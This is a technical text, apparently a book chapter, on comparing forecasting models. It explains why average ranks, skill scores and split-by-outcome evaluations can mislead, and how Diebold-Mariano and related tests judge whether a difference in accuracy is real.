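### When the better model wins less often

Average rank can favour the worse of two models even when no other model is compared and the number of datasets is huge. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simulation in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*. They drew 100,000 test sets from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scored two forecasts on each. One forecast was the true distribution, $N(0,1)$, and the other, $N(0,0.85^2)$, was too narrow. They repeated this for test sets of 4, 28 and 100 values.

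They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates the whole distribution, and quantile scores for two high quantiles. A forecast of the 99 percent quantile should exceed the outcome 99 times out of 100. For this quantile, the penalty is 0.02 for each unit the forecast is too high and 1.98 for each unit it is too low, so forecasting the true quantile gives the lowest expected penalty.

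The average score was lower for the true distribution in every case. The average ranks were:

| Values per test set | Forecast | CRPS | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | True | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| 4 | Too narrow | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| 28 | True | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 28 | Too narrow | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.42 |
| 100 | True | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| 100 | Too narrow | 1.84 | 1.71 | 1.63 |

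For the 99 percent quantile and four test values, the true distribution won only 9 percent of the comparisons. Its forecast of that quantile is 2.33, and the narrow distribution's is 1.98. If all four outcomes are below 1.98, both forecasts are too high, and the narrow one wins because it is closer. Each outcome is below 1.98 with probability 0.976, so this happens in $0.976^4 \approx 91$ percent of the test sets. In most of the other test sets, at least one outcome is high enough to make the narrow forecast lose. It can lose up to 99 times as much on a high outcome as it gains on a low one. These rare large losses enter the average at their full size, but each counts as only one defeat in the ranking.

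Let $d$ be the difference between two models' scores on a dataset. The sign of the mean of $d$ determines which model has the better average score, and the sign of its median determines which model wins on more than half of the datasets and so has the better average rank. If $d is strongly skewed, its mean and median can have opposite signs, in which case the two measures disagree. Adding test values to each dataset helps, because averages over longer test sets are less skewed, but adding datasets only makes the estimates of the mean and median more precise.

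The geometric mean of relative scores, and therefore the skill score, can also favour a distribution that is too narrow. On the 99 percent quantile, it favoured the narrow distribution over the true one by 6.6 percent with four test values, but favoured the true one with 28.

Corani and colleagues found a similar pattern in 30,490 series of daily retail sales from the M5 forecasting competition. They compared a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which gives more probability to sudden peaks in demand. On the 99.5 percent quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank for every test length up to the full 28 days, while the negative binomial always had the better average scaled score. The true distribution of real data is unknown, so they had to assume that the negative binomial was the right choice. The assumption is plausible, since earlier research supports it and, on the 97.5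 percent quantile, the negative binomial overtook the Poisson in average rank once the test was long enough.

They recommend the average scaled score when the two criteria disagree. They reached the same decisions with three different scales, but they compared only two models, on sales data with many zeros. Their advice to check at least two scales matters more for mixed data such as prices and wind power, where changing only the baseline reversed a ranking in the *EnergyBench* results.

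### The same effect in MAE and RMSE

Corani and colleagues tested forecasts of quantiles and whole distributions, so their results do not carry over directly to point forecasts. MAE is the quantile score for the median, which penalizes forecasts equally for being too high or too low, so it does not have the 99-to-1 imbalance in penalties.

Ranks by MAE are reliable in one simple case, when the test values are independent and one forecaster always gives their true median. No other fixed forecast can then have a lower MAE in more than half of the test sets. If another forecast is higher than the median, its MAE can't be lower when at least half of the test values are at or below the median, by the same balancing argument that makes the median optimal. That condition holds at least half of the time, and the same reasoning applies to a lower forecast.

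The problem also occurs when one model makes rare large errors. Suppose model A misses by 24 euros on a random 10 percent of days and by 4 euros on the rest, while model B misses by 5 euros every day. B is better in the long run, with an MAE of 5 euros against A's 6. On a test set of $n$ days, $s$ of which have a 24-euro miss, A's MAE is $4 + 20s/n$, so A wins whenever fewer than one day in 20 has such a miss. In a four-day test, A wins only if there are none, which has a probability of $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, if days are independent.

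For RMSE, a skewed price is enough. In the earlier example of a price that is 30 euros nine times out of ten and otherwise 130, forecasting 40 beats forecasting 30 on expected squared error. But the forecast of 30 has the lower RMSE on any test set in which the price spikes in fewer than one hour out of 20. The threshold is the same as in the MAE example, and so are the results if the days or hours are independent:

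| Test values per dataset | 4 | 28 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the better forecast | 34% | 78% | 96% |

Averaging the RMSEs instead of the ranks would not solve the second problem. With four test hours per dataset, the average RMSE is 18.3 for the forecast of 30 and 23.3 for the forecast of 40. This order is wrong because the square root shrinks the largest squared errors. Averaging the squared errors themselves gives the right order.

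Ranks by MAE or RMSE are least reliable when large errors are rare and each test set is too short to contain several of them. Price spikes tend to come in clusters, so the number of separate episodes matters more than the number of hours. The 1,459 test days in most of Ziel and Weron's datasets are enough to include many events that happen every few weeks. A single price task in *fev-bench* has 20 forecasts of 24 hours each and could easily miss such events.

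### What ranks are good for

Ranks need no common scale, and a few extreme values hardly affect them, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge even while criticising a test based on ranks. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's electricity data, one of the 47 series, for Danish hydropower, was zero almost throughout, so its MASE denominator was close to zero. That series alone raised the average MASE of two neural networks to around a million, but the ranks led to the same conclusion with and without it.

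With 13 models and 47 series, one series can change a model's average rank by at most 12/47, or about a quarter of a place. An average MASE of a million implies a MASE of about 47 million on the faulty series. If a competitor had a MASE of 1 on that series and the two models were equal on all the others, even the geometric mean of their error ratios would be about 1.46. Limiting the ratio to 100, as *fev-bench* does, would reduce that mean to 1.10.

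Moghadasi and Ghaderi eventually removed the series, under a rule that excludes any series with fewer than three distinct values in its input. Removal is better than using ranks when the fault is visible. Ranks protect against faults that nobody has noticed, but they reduce the influence of a model's real failure just as much as that of a bad denominator. If an average and a rank disagree, the analyst should check the datasets with the largest error ratios to see which of these caused the disagreement.

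Average rank and average MASE can disagree slightly even without a faulty series. On monthly Wikipedia page views, the model Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank, 5.15, but only the fourth-lowest average MASE (0.629, against 0.620 for Chronos-2). Each of these series had just eight test values.

### Two rankings of one leaderboard

*fev-bench* publishes both a win rate and a skill score, which measures the average proportional reduction in error, because win rates and averages fail in different ways. Its 96 datasets include 26 on energy, 20 each on retail and cloud computing, and smaller groups on economics, health, transport and nature. The data are recorded at intervals from one minute to one year. In 46 of the 100 tasks, models may use covariates, additional series such as prices, promotions or weather. In 35 tasks, they must forecast several related series at once.

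Shchur and colleagues scored the point forecasts of 21 models with MASE. The table shows some of the results, with average ranks calculated from the win rates:

| Model | Win rate | Average rank | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 3.6 | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 5.6 | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 5.8 | 30.2% |
| FlowState | 70.5% | 6.9 | 27.8% |
| Toto-1.0 | 66.6% | 7.7 | 28.2% |
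| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 8.2 | 29.8% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 62.4% | 8.5 | 27.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 61.3% | 8.7 | 26.5% |
| Seasonal naive (baseline) | 20.0% | 17.0 | 0.0% |

Chronos-2 has the highest win rate and skill score, but the order of the models below it depends on which measure is used. Toto-1.0 has a higher win rate than TabPFN-TS but a lower skill score. The geometric mean error is 0.718 times the baseline's for Toto-1.0 and 0.702 times for TabPFN-TS, so TabPFN-TS's error is about 2 percent lower on average.

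Covariates are a likely reason, since TabPFN-TS can use those whose future values are known and Toto-1.0 does not. In a separate test of probabilistic forecasts on 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, using them raised the skill score of TabPFN-TS from 34.1 to 42.5 percent. Large gains on such tasks would raise its average much more than its number of wins. If covariates are the reason, a retailer that knows its future promotions should give more weight to the skill score or, better, compare the models only on tasks with covariates known in advance.

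Win rate and skill score differ most for probabilistic forecasts. AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, has a win rate of 33.0 percent, slightly above LightGBM's 31.8 percent. But LightGBM's skill score is 21.0 percent, while that of AutoETS is −26.8 percent, far worse than the baseline. A few tasks with enormous errors probably explain the gap. AutoETS also failed on three tasks, but those can't explain it, because a failed task gets the baseline's score.

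Some ties on the leaderboard are artificial. Pretrained models may have seen a benchmark's public data in training, so developers have to declare any overlap. Shchur and colleagues replace the model's results on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt. Moirai-2.0 had an overlap on 28 percent of the tasks, which partly explains why its scores are so close to Chronos-Bolt's.

Leaving Moirai-2.0 out of the probabilistic results raised the win rate of Chronos-Bolt from 67.0 to 68.1 percent and that of TabPFN-TS from 69.7 to 70.6, but didn't change their skill scores. This difference matters when a leaderboard keeps adding models. By October 2026, Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, reported a skill score of 39.5 percent on MASE for their largest model, ahead of t0-gamma at 38.0 and TimesFM-3 at 37.8. Chronos-2 still had a skill score of 35.5, but its average win rate drops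 with each strong model added. For example, if it beats a new model on only 30 percent of the tasks, its win rate falls from 87.2 to 84.5 percent, even though its forecasts haven't changed.

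## Breaking the average down by season, hour and horizon

Win rates and skill scores both start from each model's average error on each dataset. This average covers all seasons, hours and horizons, but a model may be more accurate than another in only some of them. To check, an analyst sorts the individual forecast errors into cells, such as all winter evenings, and scores the models separately in each cell.

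### How differences cancel

Suppose two models forecast electricity prices, and half of the hours are daytime hours:

| | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE of model A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.00 |
| MAE of model B | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| B minus A | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| B divided by A | 0.90 | 1.125 | 0.99 |

Model B wins overall by 1 percent. Its errors are 10 percent smaller than A's by day but 12.5 percent larger at night.

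An overall MAE is a weighted average of the MAEs in the cells, and each cell's weight is its share of the forecasts. The difference between two models is therefore a weighted average too:

$$\mathrm{MAE}_B-\mathrm{MAE}_A=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\left(\mathrm{MAE}_{B,c}-\mathrm{MAE}_{A,c}\right),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of forecasts in cell $c$ and $n$ is the total. The day contributes 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.30 and the night 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves −0.05. If fewer than about 45 percent of the hours were daytime hours, A would win. (For RMSE, the formula holds for the mean squared errors, before the square root.)

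A wins if the two ratios are averaged instead of the errors. The average of 0.90 and 1.125 is 1.0125, so B looks 1.25 percent worse. A's lead at night is smaller in euros but larger as a percentage, because the errors at night are smaller. As in comparisons across datasets, the result depends on which model is in the denominator, and dividing A's errors by B's gives a tie. The geometric mean puts B behind by 0.6 percent either way. For someone who loses money in proportion to the errors in euros, B is the better choice regardless of these ratios.

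Better still, they could use B by day and A at night. The combined MAE would be 4.70, about 5 percent lower than B's. They couldn't tell this from the overall scores.

Differences can also cancel within a breakdown. Suppose B's MAE is 1 euro lower than A's on winter days and summer nights, and 1 euro higher on winter nights and summer days. If all four groups contain the same number of hours, the models tie in each season and also by day and by night. Only a table that splits the hours by both season and time of day shows the 1 euro difference in each group.

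Averaging weather forecast errors over the whole map can also hide differences between places. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) divides the forecasts of six machine-learning weather models by territory, subregion, income group, and land or water. On all four attributes, every model was more accurate in some groups than in others. For each model, the paper reports the largest gap in RMSE between any two groups and the variance of the groups' RMSEs. Both figures measure how uneven a model's accuracy is, so they would be zero for a model that was equally bad everywhere. Some of the unevenness may also arise because weather is harder to predict in some places. To choose a model for one country, a user needs to compare the models' errors in that country.

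### Apparent skill from differences in level

Pooling places or seasons with different typical levels can make a worthless forecast look skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict day-to-day changes in the weather. The best a forecaster can do is know each island's usual climate.

For example, suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 18 or 22 degrees on one island, and 8 or 12 on the other. Forecasting each island's average, 20 and 10, gives an MAE of 2. A baseline that forecasts the average over both islands, 15 degrees, has an MAE of 5. The forecast then has a relative error of 0.4 and a skill score of 60 percent, all of which comes from the difference between the two islands' averages. Its skill score is zero against a baseline that uses each island's own average.

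The pooled baseline also makes good and bad forecasts look more alike. A model that could predict the daily changes, with an MAE of 1, would score 80 percent, while the worthless forecast would score 60 percent. With the local baselines, the two scores would be 50 percent and zero.

Hamill and Juras drew forecasts at random from each island's climate and scored them on predicting whether the temperature would be above zero. One measure, the equitable threat score, gives 1 to a perfect forecast and should give 0 to a random one. The score rose as the islands' climates became more different. When one island's average temperature is two standard deviations above zero and the other's is two below, the formula gives the random forecasts a score of about 0.84.

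The effect is also large in real data. They scored forecasts of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day across the United States, using 25 winters of data. Pooling all locations gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415. Grouping the locations into six classes by how often that much rain falls, then averaging their scores weighted by class size, gave about 0.28. The pooled score was higher partly because the forecasts did better in wet places, which also supply most of the correctly predicted events and therefore dominate the pooled score.

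These distortions affect skill scores and scores for yes-or-no events. They can't make one model falsely appear better on MAE or RMSE, because comparing two models' errors directly needs no reference climate. For electricity prices, skill scores can mislead when the baseline ignores well-known patterns. If the baseline is the year's average price, any model that predicts higher prices in the evening will look skilful. Last week's price at the same hour is harder to beat because it already contains most of the daily and seasonal pattern.

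Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group of similar places or dates against its own reference and then averaging the scores. Another option is to define events by local standards, such as a temperature in the top tenth for its location. They also suggest checking that a forecast of the usual climate scores zero. However, small groups give noisy scores. If the analyst also computes the local average from the test data, the baseline will be too accurate and the models will seem less skilful than they are.

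The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, similarly warns that pooling gives more weight to the conditions with the most data, such as regions with many weather stations. It suggests dividing forecasts by season, region or the intensity of the observed weather. Dividing by observed intensity is risky when the aim is to compare models.

### Splits known in advance and splits by outcome

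Before making a forecast, a forecaster knows the season, the day of the week, the hour, the horizon and the official forecast of tomorrow's wind power. Splitting the average by any of these is sound, because a forecaster who does well in one of the resulting groups must have forecast well given what was known. Nobody knows in advance which hours will have extreme prices. Scoring only those hours favours models that predict spikes too often, because their false predictions on ordinary days aren't scored.

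In the earlier example, the price is 130 euros with probability 0.1 and otherwise 30. If the analyst scores only the hours with a price of 130, a model that always forecasts 130 has an MAE of 0 and one that always forecasts 30 has an MAE of 100. Over all hours, their MAEs are 90 and 10, respectively.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the problem also arises with less absurd forecasts. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. The ideal forecast equals the predictable part. A second forecast is always zero, the long-run average, and a third always adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast.

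| Forecast | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Ideal plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerated forecast is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Outcomes that high are usually due in large part to luck, which no forecaster could have foreseen. When the outcome is 2, for example, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the exaggerated forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The effect is weaker when outcomes are easy to predict, and with a strong enough signal the ideal forecast is the best on the extremes as well.

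Even the best possible forecasts will therefore seem to underestimate the highest outcomes and overestimate the lowest. Sorting errors by outcome can still help describe a model's behaviour. *Vernier* (2026), which presents a model for local surface weather, does this and finds that the model's forecasts are too low for strong winds and hot conditions and too high for cold ones. For comparisons in the extremes, *Vernier* instead uses weighted losses computed over all cases.

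The simplest remedy is to split the data by a warning sign instead of by the outcome. An analyst studying price spikes could score all days for which the official forecast showed little wind and high demand. Some of those days had spikes and others did not, so false alarms also raise a model's average error.

Splitting on the models' own forecasts is less safe in a comparison. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) considers a contest that counts only the hours in which at least one of two systems forecasts 20 millimetres of rain or more. Suppose system A forecasts 5, and system B's developer, who can see A's forecast, has a best estimate of 18. The hour won't count if the developer submits 18, but submitting 20 makes it count, and B will probably win it. Selecting hours by A's forecast alone prevents this, but A's developer can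 then avoid comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9. Developers of academic models seldom do such things, but a model that often forecasts high values will still affect which hours count. Splitting on a variable that neither model produces avoids the problem.

### Weighted losses

Taggart shows how to emphasise a range of values without discarding any cases. For absolute error and values above a threshold $a$, the weighted loss for a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$ is

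$$L_a(x,y)=\left|\max(x,a)-\max(y,a)\right|.$$

This loss raises any forecast or outcome below $a$ to $a$ and then takes the absolute error. With a threshold of 100 euros in the spike example, always forecasting 30 gives an error of 30 euros in one hour out of ten, an average of 3. Always forecasting 130 gives an error of 30 euros in the other nine, an average of 27. The median still has the lowest expected loss, so exaggerating a forecast does not improve its expected score. But forecasts of 30 and 90 get the same score, because the loss ignores differences below the threshold.

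To see what the loss means in practice, suppose many factories will each shut down tomorrow if the forecast price exceeds their own limit. A factory makes the wrong decision if its limit lies between the forecast and the actual price. The ordinary absolute error counts all such limits equally, while the weighted loss counts only those above $a$.

For squared error the formula is

$$Q_a(x,y)=(y-a)_+^2-(x-a)_+^2-2(y-x)(x-a)_+,$$

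where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Taggart tested it on 10,000 simulated cases in which system A has smaller errors than system B when the outcome is below 10, and larger errors when it is above 10:

| | System A | System B | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
| Part for values below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 | −2.16 to −1.92 |
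| Part for values above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 | 1.97 to 2.36 |

The two parts add up to the ordinary mean squared error. The overall scores don't distinguish the systems because two large, clear differences almost cancel. A's forecast is the better choice when both systems forecast less than 10, and B's is better when both forecast more.

Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on how the models differ. When Lerch and colleagues compared a true distribution with a wrong one, statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the true one than tests based on ordinary scores. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighted scores are useful when only one range of outcomes matters, since a forecast may be good there and poor elsewhere. Both positions are reasonable, because the ordinary score uses more of the evidence when one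 model is better throughout, but combines results from different ranges when each model is better in a different one, as in the table above.

A weighted squared error can also favour cautious models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, point out that it penalises a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss. With a threshold of 100, forecasting 90 when the outcome is 110 costs 100, while forecasting 110 when the outcome is 90 costs 300. (The weighted absolute error is 10 in both cases.)

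One study compared three AI weather models with the main physics-based model of the European weather centre on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when only the records that occurred were scored, while the AI models generally did better on weighted scores. The AI models predicted too few records, so most of their penalties came from misses. The physics-based model predicted records more often and was penalised more for false alarms. Scoring only the observed records ignores those false alarms, which makes that result the weaker evidence. But the weighted squared error arguably favours the AI models, because their developers trained them to minimise losses of this kind. The numbers of misses and false alarms would tell anyone who has to act on such forecasts more than either ranking.

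### ModelRadar

*ModelRadar* compares 24 methods and breaks the results down in several ways. Cerqueira and colleagues tested each method on the last 12 months or four quarters of every series. The 75,797 series come from four public collections, but 95 percent are from the M4 competition, so the overall results mostly reflect accuracy on M4.

Their error measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast $\hat y_t$ and the actual value $y_t$:

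$$\mathrm{SMAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat y_t-y_t|}{(|\hat y_t|+|y_t|)/2}.$$

Despite its name, symmetric MAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 67 percent and a forecast of 150 has an error of 40 percent.

The most accurate methods, by average SMAPE, were:

| Part of the results | Most accurate | Is the split known in advance? |
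|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | NHITS | — |
| One step ahead | ETS and Theta | Yes |
| Last step (12 months or 4 quarters ahead) | NHITS | Yes |
| Monthly series; quarterly series | NHITS in both | Yes |
| Series with a stable level | Theta | Yes, if judged on past data |
| "Hard" series | Simple exponential smoothing | No |

ETS is a family of exponential smoothing methods, and Theta combines exponential smoothing with a long-term trend. Both beat every other method one step ahead. This has little effect on the overall score because the first step supplies only one-twelfth of the forecasts for a monthly series and one-fourth for a quarterly series. ETS and Theta are good starting points for a company that only needs next month's figure.

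*Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared only seven methods but included yearly series, for 99,140 series in total. It also found that NHITS beat the classical methods only beyond the first forecast step. This is limited confirmation, since both studies use the same M3, M4 and tourism collections.

The order changes more below first place. Among the ten methods the researchers examined in detail, a neural network called TFT came second on monthly series but third from last on quarterly ones.

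The results for anomalies need more caution. Cerqueira and colleagues call a value an anomaly if it falls outside the 99 percent prediction interval of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season a year before. ETS, Theta and TFT were more accurate than NHITS on these values. But whether a value counts as an anomaly depends on the outcome, which gives an advantage to methods whose forecasts stray further from last year's value. The paper also gives results for the remaining, normal values, where NHITS was the best, so readers can check whether a method that does well on anomalies does worse on the rest. This breakdown doesn't help in choosing a method for next month, because nobody knows yet whether next month's value will be an anomaly.

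"Hard" series are the 10 percent on which the seasonal naive forecast had the largest errors, so that split also uses outcomes. It puts methods that resemble the seasonal naive forecast at a disadvantage. Simple exponential smoothing, which ignores seasons, was the best method on the hard series but had the highest error on seasonal ones. Some of its success on the hard series may therefore come from this selection. Measuring difficulty on an earlier stretch of each series would avoid this problem.

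The researchers also average each method's SMAPE over the tenth of the series on which that method did worst. NHITS was again the best, and LightGBM, which ranked poorly overall, came second. This measure suits someone who wants to avoid very large errors, but it favours a different forecast from the median. For single forecasts in the spike example, it would favour always forecasting 80 euros, because the error would then never exceed 50, but the MAE would be 50, compared with 10 for the median.

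Cerqueira and colleagues call a draw when two methods' errors are within 10 percent of each other, which is about 0.6 percentage points when SMAPE is 6 percent. By this standard, NHITS draws with the classical methods on many series, so its overall lead often makes no practical difference.

### Small cells and how to present them

Each division of the data leaves fewer days per cell, so chance plays a larger part. Suppose model B's true MAE is 0.2 euros lower than model A's in every cell, and that the difference between their daily MAEs has a standard deviation of 2 euros. If the days are independent, a test period of about four years gives:

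| Cell | Days | 95% interval | Chance that A looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 1,459 | ±0.10 | under 0.1% |
| One season | 365 | ±0.21 | 3% |
| Weekends in one season | 104 | ±0.38 | 15% |
| Public holidays | 40 | ±0.62 | 26% |

B is better in every cell by the same amount, so A's lead on public holidays is due to chance, but an analyst who saw it might look for a reason. The largest differences in a table often come from the cells with the fewest forecasts. Intervals from real data are usually wider than the ones in this example, because conditions that favour one model tend to last for several days.

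Splitting by hour keeps the same number of days in each cell but adds no new evidence. If a model gets tomorrow's wind wrong, it may be wrong in all 24 hours for the same reason, so the number of days is a better guide to the sample size than the number of forecasts.

A useful table gives the difference in MAE between the two models in each cell, an interval for that difference, and the number of days. Separate intervals for each model's MAE are much less informative, because both models miss the same price spikes, which widens both intervals. Subtracting one model's daily error from the other's removes much of this shared error. Listing each cell's contribution to the overall difference, such as the −0.30 and 0.25 in the first example, also helps readers see which cells determine the result.

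Benchmarks for long-range forecasting often publish errors for horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. The 720-step figure averages the errors over steps 1 to 720, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is at the last steps. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, propose looking separately at the errors of each forecast window (the values predicted from one origin). They suggest that large errors in windows with sudden shifts or outliers may reflect the data rather than a fault in the model. Looking at each window is a good way to find unusual periods, but leaving those windows out of a comparison would again be selection by outcome.

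The analyst should also define the cells before seeing any results. Someone who can choose afterwards whether evening runs from 17 to 20 or 18 to 22 o'clock, or whether winter lasts three months or five, can often find a version in which a favoured model wins. Even with fixed boundaries, a table of four seasons by 24 hours has 96 cells. If two models are equally good in all of them, about five of the 95 percent intervals for the difference in error will exclude zero by chance. A test that covers all the cells at once can allow for this. Without one, the analyst should treat a surprising result in a single cell as a hypothesis to check on later data.

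## Testing whether a difference is more than noise

The intervals above for small cells treated the days as independent. A formal test also has to allow for good or bad spells that last several days.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test for this problem in 1995. It uses only the loss differential, which is the loss of one model minus the loss of the other at the same time point:

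$$d_t = L(e_{A,t})-L(e_{B,t}).$$

The null hypothesis is that the expected value of $d_t$ is zero, which means that the two models are equally accurate in the long run. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}, \qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{M}\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $n$ is the number of days, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ days apart. The analyst chooses the number of lags $M$.

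Suppose that A's daily MAE is 0.05 euros lower than B's on average over 400 days, and that the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 euros. If the differences are independent, the standard error is 0.8/√400 = 0.04 and the statistic is −0.05/0.04 = −1.25. If differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3 and those further apart have none, the variance $\hat\omega^2$ is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as large. The standard error rises to 0.051 and the statistic becomes −0.99. The 400 days then estimate the mean difference only as precisely as 250 independent days would.

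If the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is true and the sample is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the hypothesis when the statistic is beyond ±1.96. Both values here are well within those limits. The p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this far from zero under the null hypothesis, is 0.21 with independent days and 0.32 with correlated ones.

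*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* recommends two one-sided tests instead, one for each direction. In the correlated case, the p-value is 0.16 for the test of an advantage for A and 0.84 for the test of an advantage for B. Running both tests at the 5 percent level and reporting whichever rejects amounts to a two-sided test at the 10 percent level.

The test's assumptions all concern the loss differential. Its mean and variance must be constant, and the correlation between its values on two days must depend only on how far apart the days are and fade reasonably fast as that gap grows. A market reform that turns the better model into the worse one violates these assumptions. The forecast errors need not follow a normal distribution, the two models' errors may be correlated, and the forecasts may even come from a survey.

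In theory, under squared loss, the errors of the best possible forecast $h$ steps ahead are correlated over at most $h-1$ steps. Forecasts one day ahead would then need no lags, and *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* uses the plain standard deviation in its formula, which gives −1.25 in the example. But real forecasts are seldom the best possible, and volatile periods tend to cluster, which adds correlation to the loss differential. An analyst should therefore check the correlations before leaving them out.

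*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test becomes less able to detect a real difference as correlation increases. When correlation is strong enough, the test can't distinguish a real difference from none, and it often rejects equal accuracy even when the models are equally accurate. The paper compares a simple statistical model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 percent. When inflation stays above 2 percent for a long time, the constant forecast is too low throughout, so its errors are highly persistent. The test did not reject equal accuracy, even at short horizons where the constant forecast was less accurate. An advantage over a crude baseline can therefore be harder to demonstrate than one over a close competitor.

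### Small samples

With few forecasts, the test rejects a true null hypothesis too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For 400 forecasts one step ahead, the factor is 0.999 and makes no practical difference. For 16 forecasts six steps ahead, it is 0.66 and the critical value is 2.13, so the uncorrected statistic has to exceed about 3.25 instead of 1.96.

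The correction can't help if the estimated variance $\hat\omega^2$ is negative, which is possible because the covariances in the sum are estimates. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got a negative variance in about 20 percent of samples of 16 forecasts and over 40 percent of samples of eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating such a variance as zero, but a two-sided test then rejects automatically. For forecasts several steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues got the best results with an earlier method by Coroneo and Iacone, which uses stricter critical values and estimates the variance from the slow cycles in the loss differential, so the estimate can't be negative.

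### One test per hour or one per day

Putting all 9,600 hourly differences from 400 days into one series would be a mistake, because differences within a day are related in a way that the test's assumptions may not cover. Electricity researchers either run a separate test for each hour, with one difference per day in each, or add up each model's absolute errors over the day and run a single test on

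$$d_t=\sum_{h=1}^{24}|e_{A,t,h}|-\sum_{h=1}^{24}|e_{B,t,h}|.$$

The whole-day test can detect a small advantage spread over many hours. Suppose B is better by 0.05 euros on average in every hour, each hourly difference has a standard deviation of 1 euro, and the differences in any two hours of the same day have a correlation of 0.2. Over 400 independent days, each hourly statistic is about 1, so most hourly tests are not significant. Averaging over the day reduces the standard deviation to 0.48 euros and raises the statistic to 2.07, which is significant.

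Hourly tests can detect advantages that cancel over the day. If B is better by 0.3 euros in 12 hours and worse by 0.3 in the other 12, the hourly statistics are around 6 and −6, but the whole-day statistic is around zero. Ziel and Weron found such a case in Belgium, where each of two models was significantly better at some hours but the whole-day test found no significant difference between them.

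The number of significant hours is hard to interpret by itself. Chance alone produces about one rejection in 24 tests, and because the hours are correlated, false rejections tend to come in groups. A significant whole-day result may come from only a few hours.

For squared errors, the whole-day test in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* takes the square root of each day's sum before subtracting, so it compares average daily RMSEs. To test the RMSE over the whole period, an analyst should leave out the square root.

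### Differences that a forecaster can predict

Two models can be equally accurate on average and still differ predictably, for example if one is better in windy weather and the other in calm weather. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that nothing known when the forecasts are made predicts which of them will be more accurate:

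$$E[d_{t+1}\mid \text{information at time } t]=0.$$

The analyst chooses variables that a forecaster would know at time $t$, such as a constant, the latest loss difference or the official wind forecast. The simplest version of the test, which assumes the differences are equally variable at all times, regresses $d_{t+1}$ on these variables. The statistic is $nR^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the sum of squared differences that the regression explains. Under the null hypothesis, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per variable.

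With only a constant, $nR^2$ in the 400-day example is 1.56, the square of the Diebold-Mariano statistic of −1.25 apart from rounding. This is below the 5 percent threshold of 3.84, so the test doesn't reject. If the analyst adds today's difference as a predictor of tomorrow's and their correlation is 0.3, the statistic rises to about 37, far above the new threshold of 5.99. This is strong evidence that the difference is predictable, although the same correlation weakened the evidence about its average.

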